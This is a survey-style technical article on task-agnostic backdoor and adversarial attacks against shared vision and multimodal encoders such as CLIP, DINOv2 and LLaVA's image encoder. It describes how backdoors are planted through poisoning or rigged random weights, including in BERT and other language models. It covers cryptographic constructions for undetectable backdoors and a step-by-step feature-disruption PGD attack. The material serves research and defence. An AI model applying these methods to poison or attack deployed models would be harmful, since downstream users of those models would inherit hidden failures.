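# Task-agnostic backdoor and adversarial attacks on vision and multimodal foundation models

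## Shared encoders and attacks without a target task

A foundation model is a large model that developers pre-train on broad data and others reuse for many tasks. In computer vision, the part they reuse is usually an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing it, called its features or embedding. A company that needs to sort traffic signs or find tumours on microscope slides rarely trains a network from scratch. It downloads an encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP or Meta's DINOv2 and adds a small part, the head, that turns features into answers. Each such task is called a downstream task.

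An attacker builds a task-agnostic attack using only the pre-trained model, without using any particular downstream task. Some of these attacks are backdoors, hidden behaviours that the attacker plants in the model before release and later activates with a trigger, such as a sticker. Others are adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that cause errors in a model nobody has tampered with. Many applications share one encoder, so a single attack might work against all of them. Whether it does depends mostly on how much the attacker must know about the victim's task and how much of the original encoder remains after the victim adapts it.

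### Pre-training the encoder

Most current encoders learn without hand-made labels, so the training procedure has to get its signal from the data itself. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, describe how SimCLR, a popular contrastive method, does this with images alone. It takes a batch of N images and makes two randomly altered versions of each (cropped, blurred and so on), which gives 2N. For two versions i and j of the same image the loss is

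$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where z is the vector that the network computes for a version, sim is cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is small when two versions of one picture have similar vectors and the other pictures in the batch have dissimilar ones.

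CLIP swaps the second version of the image for a caption. A batch of N image-text pairs contains N true pairs and N(N − 1) wrong combinations, and training pulls the embeddings of the true pairs together and pushes those of the wrong combinations apart. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that OpenAI used 400 million pairs from the internet. Because CLIP trains a text encoder alongside the image encoder, it can classify images without a trained head. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence is nearest to the image in the embedding space. The French company Mistral used the same loss for the encoder in *Clipstral* (2026), with about 7.6 billion image-text pairs and roughly 150,000 of them in every training step.

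DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn by self-distillation, which *Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026) describes for the original DINO. Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, process crops of the same image. The student gets every crop and the teacher only the large ones. Gradient descent updates only the student, moving its output closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. DINOv2 adds a training objective that uses masked image patches, and its developers trained it on 142 million curated images. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that the largest version has 1.1 billion parameters.

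In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) aimed for features that would work across tasks without further training the encoder. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the method up to a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a single frozen encoder could beat specialised systems at object detection and segmentation.

### Adapting it to a task

Linear probing is the least compute-intensive way to use an encoder. The victim (whoever builds on the attacked encoder) freezes it, computes features for some labelled images and trains one linear layer, called the head, on them. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares encoders this way on detecting attempts to spoof a face-recognition system. Some heads are a little larger. For chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025)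 put a head of about 2.1 million parameters on the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, so the part trained locally was about 1/3,300 the size of the downloaded encoder.

LoRA adapts the encoder by adding the product of two thin matrices to an original weight matrix W, giving W + BA. Training changes only B and A. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a thin side of 8, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. *RootQuantV2* (2026) uses a LoRA variant with DINOv3 to measure plant roots in photographs, and reports no improvement from also unfreezing the encoder's top blocks. In full fine-tuning, the victim trains all the weights in both the encoder and the head.

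How much of an attacker's tampering survives depends on how the encoder is adapted. A linear probe leaves the tampered encoder unchanged. LoRA keeps the tampered weights but adds a learned update to them, so the effective weights change. Full fine-tuning can overwrite any of the weights.

According to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), encoders are also increasingly used as the frozen visual part of vision-language models, where the language model receives one vector per image patch (196 in that paper's encoder) rather than a single summary vector. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that such systems can inherit the weaknesses of their encoders.

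### One classifier, two attacks

Take a traffic-sign classifier. Write f for the encoder and g for the head, so that the answer for a photo x is g(f(x)).

In a backdoor attack, the attacker replaces f with an altered encoder f′ before the victim does anything. On ordinary photos, f′ gives nearly the same features as f, but on any photo that contains the trigger, such as a small yellow square, it gives features the attacker chose. The attacker creates f′ by poisoning, which means altering either the training data or the weights directly, and then publishes it. The victim downloads f′ and trains g on clean photos. *Mudjacking* (2024) notes that the downstream classifier inherits the flaw even if its own data and training are sound. An earlier example appears in *BadNets* (2017), where a backdoored sign classifier retrained on Swedish signs still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was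 in the picture.

In an adversarial attack, the victim's f and g are left unmodified, and the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the photo x. A perturbation budget limits the size of δ. A common budget lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is hard to see. In a task-specific attack, the attacker computes δ by following the gradient of the loss on the head's output, g(f(x + δ)). A task-agnostic attack, as in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025), leaves out g and pushes f(x + δ) as far as possible from f(x). A single δ that works on many different photos is called a universal perturbation.

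A backdoor attacker has to get people to download a compromised encoder once, and then only needs to add a trigger, such as a sticker, to an input. A perturbation attacker does not need to tamper with the supply chain, but must be able to alter the input for every attack. Perturbation attacks work best when the attacker has the encoder's weights, which anyone can download for most of these encoders.

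### How much the attacker knows

"Task-agnostic" sounds like a yes-or-no property. In practice the papers assume quite different amounts of knowledge, and four degrees cover most of them.

| The attacker knows | In the traffic-sign case |
|---|---|
| Exact head | The finished classifier, including the weights of g |
| Target class | That somebody will classify signs and that "stop" will be one of the classes; perhaps a few photos of stop signs |
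| Task family | That the victim will sort whole images into classes, but not which classes |
| Encoder only | The published encoder, and nothing about its later use |

An attack that needs the exact head is task-specific by definition. The labels are less precise for attacks that need less. BadEncoder, which writes a backdoor into an image encoder, needs no data from the victim but does need at least one picture of the target class, so it belongs in the target-class row. The attack in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) belongs there too, and the paper is unusually explicit about what the attack requires. *Poison-then-Hide* calls its attacker "task-conditioned", meaning someone who can guess the task and the class well enough to collect a small dataset for it, and does not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. The attacker in *BadBone* (2026) has samples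 of the victim's own task data and lacks only the small prompt that the victim will train, which puts the attack between target class and exact head.

Knowing the victim's type of task helps an attacker because different task heads use different outputs from the encoder. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacked language models, tying the trigger to the vector that summarises a sentence when the victim would classify sentences, and to the trigger word's own vector when the victim would label individual words. An attacker who cannot guess the type of task has to corrupt both vectors.

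An attacker who has only the encoder also has no class to target yet. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) argues that someone who releases a backdoored audio encoder cannot know the labels or even the type of output that victims will use, so no target label could make sense for all of them. The paper's attack is therefore untargeted, meaning that it aims for any wrong answer rather than a particular one.

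Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) partly solved this problem in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. They planted six triggers, each tied to its own fixed feature vector. Once the victim has trained a classification head, the head assigns each vector to a class. With access to the deployed classifier, the attacker can find out which class by giving it an input that contains only the trigger. Zhang and colleagues reported 100% success on image models, but every image task they tested had two classes, and the figure for each class was the best over several training runs. They concede that the method is hard to apply when classes outnumber triggers.

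They also call their attacker "black-box" because it has no downstream data, even though it rewrites the encoder's weights. The terms white-box and black-box more usually describe access to the model under attack, and Jain and colleagues use them this way. In that sense, an encoder-only attacker can have full white-box access to the encoder.

### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs. A backdoored model's clean accuracy should stay close to that of a model without the backdoor, or the victim may notice. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. For a targeted attack, that usually means the share of triggered inputs that get the target label. This can overstate the attack's effect, because some inputs would have got that label without the trigger.

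Suppose a test set has 1,000 sign photos, of which 400 show speed limits, and the attacker wants every photo labeled "speed limit". A clean classifier labels 360 of those 400 correctly and mistakes 20 of the other 600 for speed limits. One possible trigger does nothing, while another flips half of the 580 non-speed-limit photos that the classifier did not already mistake for speed limits.

| | Useless trigger | Half-working trigger |
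|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit photos labelled "speed limit" | 360 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Other photos labelled "speed limit" | 20 of 600 | 310 of 600 |
| ASR | 38.0% | 67.0% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 48.3% |

The useless trigger has an ASR of 38% on an unattacked model, and the 67% can only be interpreted against this baseline. Jin and colleagues also report the flip rate, a stricter measure that excludes photos whose true class is the target and counts only those whose answer the trigger changed to the target.

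Baselines this high occur. Jia and colleagues measured baselines of 37.5% and 46.1% with an untouched encoder on SVHN, a set of house-number digits, because their target digit was the most common one. The baseline was under 3% on traffic signs with 43 classes. *Backdoor Attacks to Pre-trained Unified Foundation Models* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports baselines of 50.9% on a two-class text task and 10.4% on ten-class images. The worst case is Jin and colleagues' test of an older attack, Latent Backdoor, on tumour slides with "no tumour" as the target. The ordinary ASR was 57.0% but the flip rate was 1.9%, so the trigger had almost no effect.

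An untargeted attack needs a baseline too. There it is the honest model's error rate on the same triggered inputs.

### From text models to images

The term "task-agnostic backdoor" comes from work on language. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) attacked BERT, a Google model that learns by guessing masked words. It inserted a rare string such as "cf" or "bb" at a random place in Wikipedia sentences, replaced the correct answer for the masked word with a random word, and trained BERT further on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The attacker had complete control of the pre-trained model but knew nothing about how it would later be used.

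They then fine-tuned the result on ten tasks. With the trigger present, accuracy on a two-class sentiment task was 51.3%, compared with 92.2% for a model without the backdoor. Question answering was affected least, losing 19% to 29% of its score. On clean text, most tasks lost about 1% or less, though one lost 7.7%. Swapping the answer for its antonym did not work at all, perhaps because a word and its opposite fit the same sentences.

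BadPre lets an attacker damage a model's performance but not choose which wrong answers it gives. On one task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, triggered accuracy fell to 31.6% and the F1 score (which depends on correctly identified paraphrases) fell to zero. A classifier that always answers "no" would produce this pattern, but the attacker did not select that answer. Du and colleagues object that disrupting a model in this way differs from what people normally mean by a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues had posted a similar attack nine months before BadPre, which they called "universal", and had tested it on images as well as text.

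BadPre's method is awkward to apply to images. Text has a fixed vocabulary with strings so rare that a victim's data will hardly ever contain them, which helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning, but images have no such vocabulary. BadPre also corrupts the answers to one training exercise. Contrastive learning and self-distillation have no answer word to replace, so an attacker has to write a loss on the features themselves. Siméoni and colleagues similarly observe that, in ordinary training, the discrete nature of language makes such exercises straightforward to set up, while the continuous signal of images does not. Augmentation, the random cropping and distortion of training images, may also hide a pasted trigger, as Yuan and colleagues suspected when they attacked OFA, a model that handles text and images with shared weights. They add that with several modalities it is also hard to find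 one loss and one trigger that work for all tasks.

Chen and colleagues argue that a text trigger needs more care than an image trigger because an inserted word can change a sentence's meaning, though others in this literature consider images the harder case. Perturbations are easier to make for images because pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can adjust them by tiny amounts along a gradient, which isn't possible with words. Zhang and colleagues tested Softmax Attack, an older method that searches for harmful inputs using only the pre-trained weights. Its success rate ranged from 4.0% to 92.2% across the image classes they tried and never exceeded 30.4% on text.

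## What can be proved about attacks on shared features

Proofs for linear heads show when moving an image's features can or cannot change the classifier's answer. The backdoor proofs are instead about what a defender can learn from a model and examples of its trigger. Most of these results cover networks much simpler than CLIP or DINOv2.

### Linear heads

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about a linear head on top of any encoder f. The head is a matrix W with one row W_j for each class j. The score, or logit, for class j is s_j(x) = W_j f(x), where f(x) are the features of input x, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

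The first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the loss. Take n images x_i with labels y_i, perturbations δ smaller than a budget ε, and the cross-entropy loss ℓ that most classifiers use. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\ell(Wf(x_i+\delta),y_i)-\ell(Wf(x_i),y_i)\Big] \;\le\; 2\,\max_j\|W_j\|_2\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2$$

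The left side is the average damage. On the right, the 2 comes from the fact that cross-entropy can change by at most twice the largest change in any logit, and max‖W_j‖ is the length of the head's longest row. The last factor, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, is the largest feature shift that an allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over the images. Their full theorem concerns the expected loss over all images, not only these n. It holds with probability at least 1 − ρ and adds a sampling term, C√(ln(2/ρ)/2n), where C is an upper limit on the loss.

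Computing the sensitivity score requires images but no labels or head. A publisher could compute it before anyone chooses a task, and the bound would hold on those images for every linear head whose rows stay below a given length.

The second theorem is about single predictions. If the classifier assigns x to class y, no perturbation within the budget can change that answer as long as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{s_y(x)-s_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

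The right side is the margin, the distance in feature space from f(x) to the nearest decision boundary. The result follows because a feature shift v changes the gap between two scores by (W_y − W_j)·v, and a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths.

Suppose two classes have logits 4 and 1, and ‖W_y − W_j‖ is 2. The margin is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A feature shift of length 1.2 can shrink the gap of 3 by at most 2.4, so the prediction cannot change. A shift of length 2 could shrink the gap by as much as 4 and change the prediction, but only if it points within about 41 degrees of the direction straight toward the boundary. A shift parallel to the boundary leaves the gap at 3.

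So stable features protect every linear head of bounded weight, but a particular head may still withstand an attack when the features are unstable. An attacker with access only to the encoder cannot know where the head's decision boundaries will be. With 1,024 features and ten classes, the differences between the head's rows span at most nine dimensions, and a shift confined to the other 1,015 changes no predictions. A large feature distance is therefore weak evidence that an attack works, and only experiments with trained heads can show how much of the shift has no effect.

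### How loose the bounds are

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on two encoders built with adversarial training, in which the model is attacked at every training step and trained on the resulting images. One encoder was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and the other on ImageNet. Across six combinations of encoder and new task, the measured increase in loss, divided by the constants, was 12 to 55 times smaller than the sensitivity score that bounds it.

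The margin condition also missed many robust predictions:

| Encoder's training data and new task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images meeting the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| ImageNet, then Intel landscape photos | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, then Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |

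Every image that met the condition withstood the attack. However, the theorem depends on the largest feature shift that any allowed perturbation could cause, which Nern and colleagues estimated with a 20-step gradient search. If the search missed the largest shift for some images, the figures in the last column are too high.

The sensitivity score also depends on the images. For the ImageNet encoder, it was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, whose small clothing images had to be enlarged to fit. A publisher who measures a low score on the pre-training data therefore can't promise a low score on a victim's very different data.

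Full fine-tuning changes f, so the score measured before release no longer reliably predicts accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder raised clean accuracy to 94.2% but cut accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.5%. The theorems still apply to the fine-tuned model, but they require new measurements of its feature shifts.

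### Non-linear heads and deep encoders

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, proved a bound that allows non-linear heads. It assumes that the head's loss changes by at most M_C for each unit of feature shift. The increase in loss under attack is then at most

$$M_C\sqrt{2-2\tau\,(\ln(M+1)-L_{\text{con}})}$$

where L_con is a contrastive loss that treats an image and its attacked version as a matching pair, M is the number of non-matching images and τ is the temperature. Nobody needs labels to compute L_con, which ties the bound to the way that encoders like SimCLR learn. The difficulty moves into M_C. For a head with several layers, the easy way to bound it is to multiply the layers' own constants, so three layers that can each stretch distances tenfold give 1,000, and the bound may become useless.

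Neither theorem supplies a guaranteed number for a large encoder, because finding the true worst-case shift is intractable for general neural networks. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, get around this by changing the encoder. Their smoothed version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and averages the features. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For a perturbation of total length ε, the similarity between the smoothed features of the attacked image and the original clean features is at least

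$$2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\epsilon/\sigma\big)-1$$

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If c is 0.8, then S is 0.9, and a perturbation half as long as σ cannot push the similarity below about 0.57. The theorem holds for an encoder of any depth, and Xia and colleagues extend it to heads that compare features by cosine similarity, as CLIP does with its class descriptions.

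The guaranteed distances are small. With σ at 0.5, CLIP's similarity was certain to stay above 0.5 only up to an average perturbation length of 0.101, or 0.455 after Xia and colleagues added trained denoising modules. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. Real attacks needed more than the guaranteed distance to succeed. The strongest attack tested left 98% of images above the 0.5 threshold at a length of 2, but only 5.4% at a length of 8. Estimating S for the guarantee took 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

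### Robustness inherited from pre-training

Adversarial training is costly, so it would help if the publisher could do it once and every victim could then train a head in the ordinary way. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, proved that this works in a simplified setting. Their data model is

$$Z = MX + \xi$$

X is a list of d hidden properties, only about k of which are non-zero in any example. The matrix M rotates X into the observed values Z, and ξ is Gaussian noise. The label depends only on X. The encoder is the first layer of a two-layer network, and each of its units outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold.

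Many sets of weights reach the lowest ordinary loss in this setting, and some of them are fragile. If a unit responds to a mixture of properties, one active property switches it on, and an attacker can then use the unit to influence the inactive properties in the mixture. In what the paper calls a purified network, each unit responds to a single property, so an attacker can exploit only the active ones. If d = 1,000 and k = 10, as in the paper's simulation, and the label depends equally on all the properties, the damage from a small perturbation is proportional to about √10 (3.2) in a purified network and to as much as √1,000 (32) when all the mixed units are switched on.

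Xing and colleagues proved that when supervised adversarial training gets close to the lowest possible loss, almost all units are purified. If an encoder is perfectly purified, a head trained on clean data for a new task suffers only the smaller kind of damage, of order ε√k. This second result falls slightly outside what the first guarantees, since it requires every unit to be purified, and it also requires the new task's data to share the same M. The proofs compare finished solutions and leave out the path of training, so the negative half of the result establishes only that some encoder with the lowest ordinary loss is fragile, not that ordinary training would arrive at it.

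For contrastive pre-training, Xing and colleagues found that attacks on pairs of different images penalise mixed units, while attacks on two views of one image hardly do. Their result depends on tying the output layer to the first layer by a fixed formula, which real contrastive training does not do.

The experiments used ResNet-18, a much deeper network than the theory covers, pre-trained and tested on CIFAR-10. After ordinary pre-training and with an ordinary head, accuracy was 95.5% on clean images and 0.1% under attack. Supervised adversarial pre-training with an ordinary head gave 84.7% on clean images and 42.9% under attack, and the contrastive version gave 83.1% and 39.3%. Adversarially training only the head barely helped, giving 47.7% and 10.9%.

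A newer paper, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), has a stronger negative result in another simplified setting, where a linear transformer learns a new task from examples in its input. In this setting, no minimiser of the standard pre-training loss is robust. Neither paper's theory covers self-distillation, the method used to train DINOv2.

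### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for a defender who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for a defender who can read all the weights. Both terms describe the defender's access here, not the attacker's.

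Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a small network alongside the classifier that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature on another part. If it is, the added network sets the output. If one-way functions exist (the basic assumption of cryptography), nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models give different outputs. But a defender who reads the weights may well notice the extra network. The researchers also show how to rewrite any network, with one more layer, so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning would not remove such a backdoor, but the victim might notice that the model learns nothing.

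The white-box construction is closer to the problem of shared encoders. The encoder has a single layer of random weights r_i, and each feature is cos(2π(⟨r_i, x⟩ + b_i)). The victim trains only a linear head that separates two classes. An honest developer would draw the r_i from a Gaussian distribution, but the attacker draws them from one that hides a secret vector. Adding this vector to x shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every feature and therefore the output of any such head.

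This attacker needs no knowledge of the task and can even run the prescribed training on the victim's own data, as long as they control the random number generator. Telling the two distributions apart would require efficiently solving lattice problems that are thought to be hard enough to base post-quantum cryptography on. A similar construction for one-layer ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

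These encoders have one hidden layer, and its weights stay random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this makes the proof easier because the honest weights come from a known distribution, which the attacker can imitate. Nobody can write down the distribution of a trained deep encoder's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive further gradient descent.

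*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box proofs to deep networks, but for a different kind of backdoor. The first layer must be a fixed Gaussian matrix A that compresses n input values to m, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The attacker picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s and draws A so that Az is almost zero. The inputs x and x + z then get nearly identical features even though they differ in every value. Matrices drawn without a backdoor also have such vectors, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently.

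The attacker can make two different inputs look alike to the model, but this alone does not let them steer an input to a chosen class. Even a defender with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only order √(m/n) in telling backdoored models from clean ones, or about 0.1 for a hundredfold compression, ignoring constants and logarithms. CLIP and DINOv2 train their first layers, so the proof does not cover them.

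For ordinary trained classifiers, the claim that a backdoor can be undetectable is so far a conjecture. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a ResNet and a Vision Transformer by strengthening a direction the network had already learned for telling two classes apart. They conjecture that no practical test can detect the change. They criticise a recent proof by Choudhary and others, which covers pre-trained classifiers, because it compares the backdoored weights with clean weights plus Gaussian noise, and ordinary training doesn't produce weights like that.

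### Backdoors that a defender can reconstruct

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn to recognise a working backdoor's triggers, provided the trigger rule reaches the model only through the training labels. Let V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker labels 1,000 examples according to V and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned V from those examples. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers with the same error rates. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install the backdoor this way.

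Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret key that covered all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, although the attacker's models had fitted more than 80% of their training examples.

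This is compatible with the undetectable backdoors because the theorems allow the attacker different channels into the model.

| Result | How the secret gets in | What the defender has | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Attacker adds a network | Queries only | Cannot detect it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Attacker alters the random draws | All weights and training data | Cannot detect it |
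| Bogdanov and colleagues | Attacker alters the random first layer | All weights | Detects it barely better than by guessing |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | All weights and labelled trigger examples | Can reconstruct the trigger rule |

Under Kaneko's definition, the secret cannot influence the architecture, the starting weights or the random draws, and training inputs cannot be optimised against a secret key. If an attacker could install a hard-to-learn rule through labels alone, training on those labels would be an efficient way to learn the rule, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard to learn.

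Detecting a backdoor and reconstructing its rule are also separate problems. A defender who has only the model cannot detect Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor, but anyone who has one input both with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Kaneko likewise assumes that the defender has representative triggers, which in practice might come from investigating an incident or from trigger inversion (searching the model for inputs that set off the backdoor).

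Kaneko's theorem gives no general protection to people who download a malicious encoder, because the publisher controls its weights and randomness. The theorem is more relevant to attackers who can only add examples to a training set, but its assumptions do not fully match label-free pre-training. CLIP's captions might count as labels, but SimCLR and DINOv2 use no labels, so the trigger has to enter through the images. Encoders also output features, whereas Kaneko's models give a fixed response, so a proof for encoders would first need a way to tell from the features alone whether the backdoor has been activated.

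## Experiments that alter single images to disrupt features

Theorems about linear heads bound the damage that a shift in features can do, but experiments are needed to measure how often a shift changes a real classifier's prediction. For these experiments, researchers take an unmodified public encoder, compute a separate perturbation for each image, and test the altered images on heads that the attack never used.

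### Pushing an image away from its own features

Pulfer and colleagues tried this on 18 Vision Transformers (ViTs) from seven families, including four sizes of DINOv2. The smallest had 21 million parameters and the largest 1.1 billion. The attack has five steps:

1. Run some ordinary images through the encoder f and average their features to get a mean vector μ.
2. Compute the features of the image x that is to be attacked and subtract the mean, which gives f(x) − μ.
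3. Do the same for the current altered image, which gives f(x + δ) − μ, and compute the cosine similarity between the two centred vectors.
4. Use backpropagation to find how each colour value affects the similarity, and move the values a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Cut back any change that exceeds the budget and return to step 3.

This procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), and the "projection" is the cutting back in step 5. Pulfer and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each image and let each colour value change by at most 8 steps. They then rounded each result to whole colour values, saved it as a PNG file and loaded it again before testing. This rules out attacks that depend on fractions of a colour step, which an image file can't store.

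Centring is needed because cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, and the features of some encoders all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. For example, two very different images might have features (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting a mean of (10, 0) gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. In practice, centring strengthened the attack only slightly, lowering accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2 and from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden patches.

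To compare attacks fairly, Pulfer and colleagues aimed for the same image quality for each one, a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 dB. PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in a colour value. At 40 dB, the root-mean-square change is 2.55, or 1% of the 255-point range.

### Class tokens and patch tokens

A ViT cuts the image into small squares and outputs one vector for each, called a patch token. It also outputs a class token, which summarises the whole image. An attacker can apply the loss to the patch tokens, the class token, or both.

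Pulfer and colleagues trained heads for classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel) on top of frozen DINOv2 encoders, using the PASCAL VOC photo collection. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. For comparison, they ran task-specific attacks through each head.

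| Attack | Small DINOv2, accuracy | Small DINOv2, mIoU | Base DINOv2, accuracy | Base DINOv2, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Task-agnostic, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Task-agnostic, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Task-agnostic, both | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Task-specific, classification | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Task-specific, segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

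Ordinary distortions did far less harm. With the small encoder, accuracy was still 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression and 88.5% after a 90° rotation.

To express how much an attacker loses by not knowing the task, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency as

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{\text{score under task-agnostic attack} - \text{clean score}}{\text{score under task-specific attack} - \text{clean score}}$$

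For the class-token attack on the small encoder's segmentation, this is (19.2 − 81.4)/(9.2 − 81.4) = 62.2/72.2, or 86%. For the patch-token attack, it is 97%.

On the base encoder, the patch-token attack reaches 102% for segmentation. An attacker who knows the head could always choose the same perturbation as one who doesn't, so a figure above 100% means that the task-specific search missed the best attack. The measure therefore depends on the strength of the task-specific attack in the denominator. Elsewhere in the paper, a task-specific attack on the same small encoder left segmentation at 11.8 instead of 9.2, which would raise the 86% to 89%.

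Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks carry over poorly to other tasks, but the table supports this only for attacks carried from segmentation to classification. The attack on segmentation left classification accuracy above 40%. On the small encoder, the attack on classification hurt segmentation about as much as the class-token attack did, and on the base encoder it did more damage. In their example images, the classification attack barely moved the outlines of objects and mostly changed the labels inside them, which lowers mIoU sharply.

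How far the class token moves is also a poor guide to the damage. In a test on the small encoder, the class-token attack lowered the cosine similarity between the old and new class tokens to −0.8 and left 7.5% of classifications correct. The patch-token attack lowered it only to −0.3 but left 0.1% correct. Attacking a middle layer's output was the least effective. When Pulfer and colleagues targeted the class token in the sixth of twelve layers, accuracy stayed at 91.1%, although targeting the third layer cut it to 27.1%. They have no explanation for this.

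Patch tokens matter even more for vision-language models such as LLaVA, whose language model never receives the class token. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked only the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 and scored the model's captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. The score was 115.5 on clean images. With changes of at most 4 colour steps, attacking the class token cut it to 25.5, attacking both kinds of token cut it to 10.5, and attacking only the patch tokens cut it to 7.1. In both studies, attacking the class token along with the patch tokens was less effective than attacking the patch tokens alone, perhaps because the search then has to divide a fixed amount of change between two aims.

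Mei and colleagues also argue theoretically that an attack on the class token disturbs the language model's input at most about 3/√n times as much as an attack on n patch tokens, or 0.19 times as much with 256 patches. The argument assumes that both attacks move their own targets by the same amount. This may not hold in practice, so their experiment is the better evidence.

Before either study, *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) used patch-by-patch cosine similarity on open foundation models to attack downstream tasks, and found it more effective than flattening all the features into one vector. Its attack targeted the tokens of every layer, whereas Pulfer and colleagues got their best results by targeting only the last layer.

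### Retrieval, captions and questions

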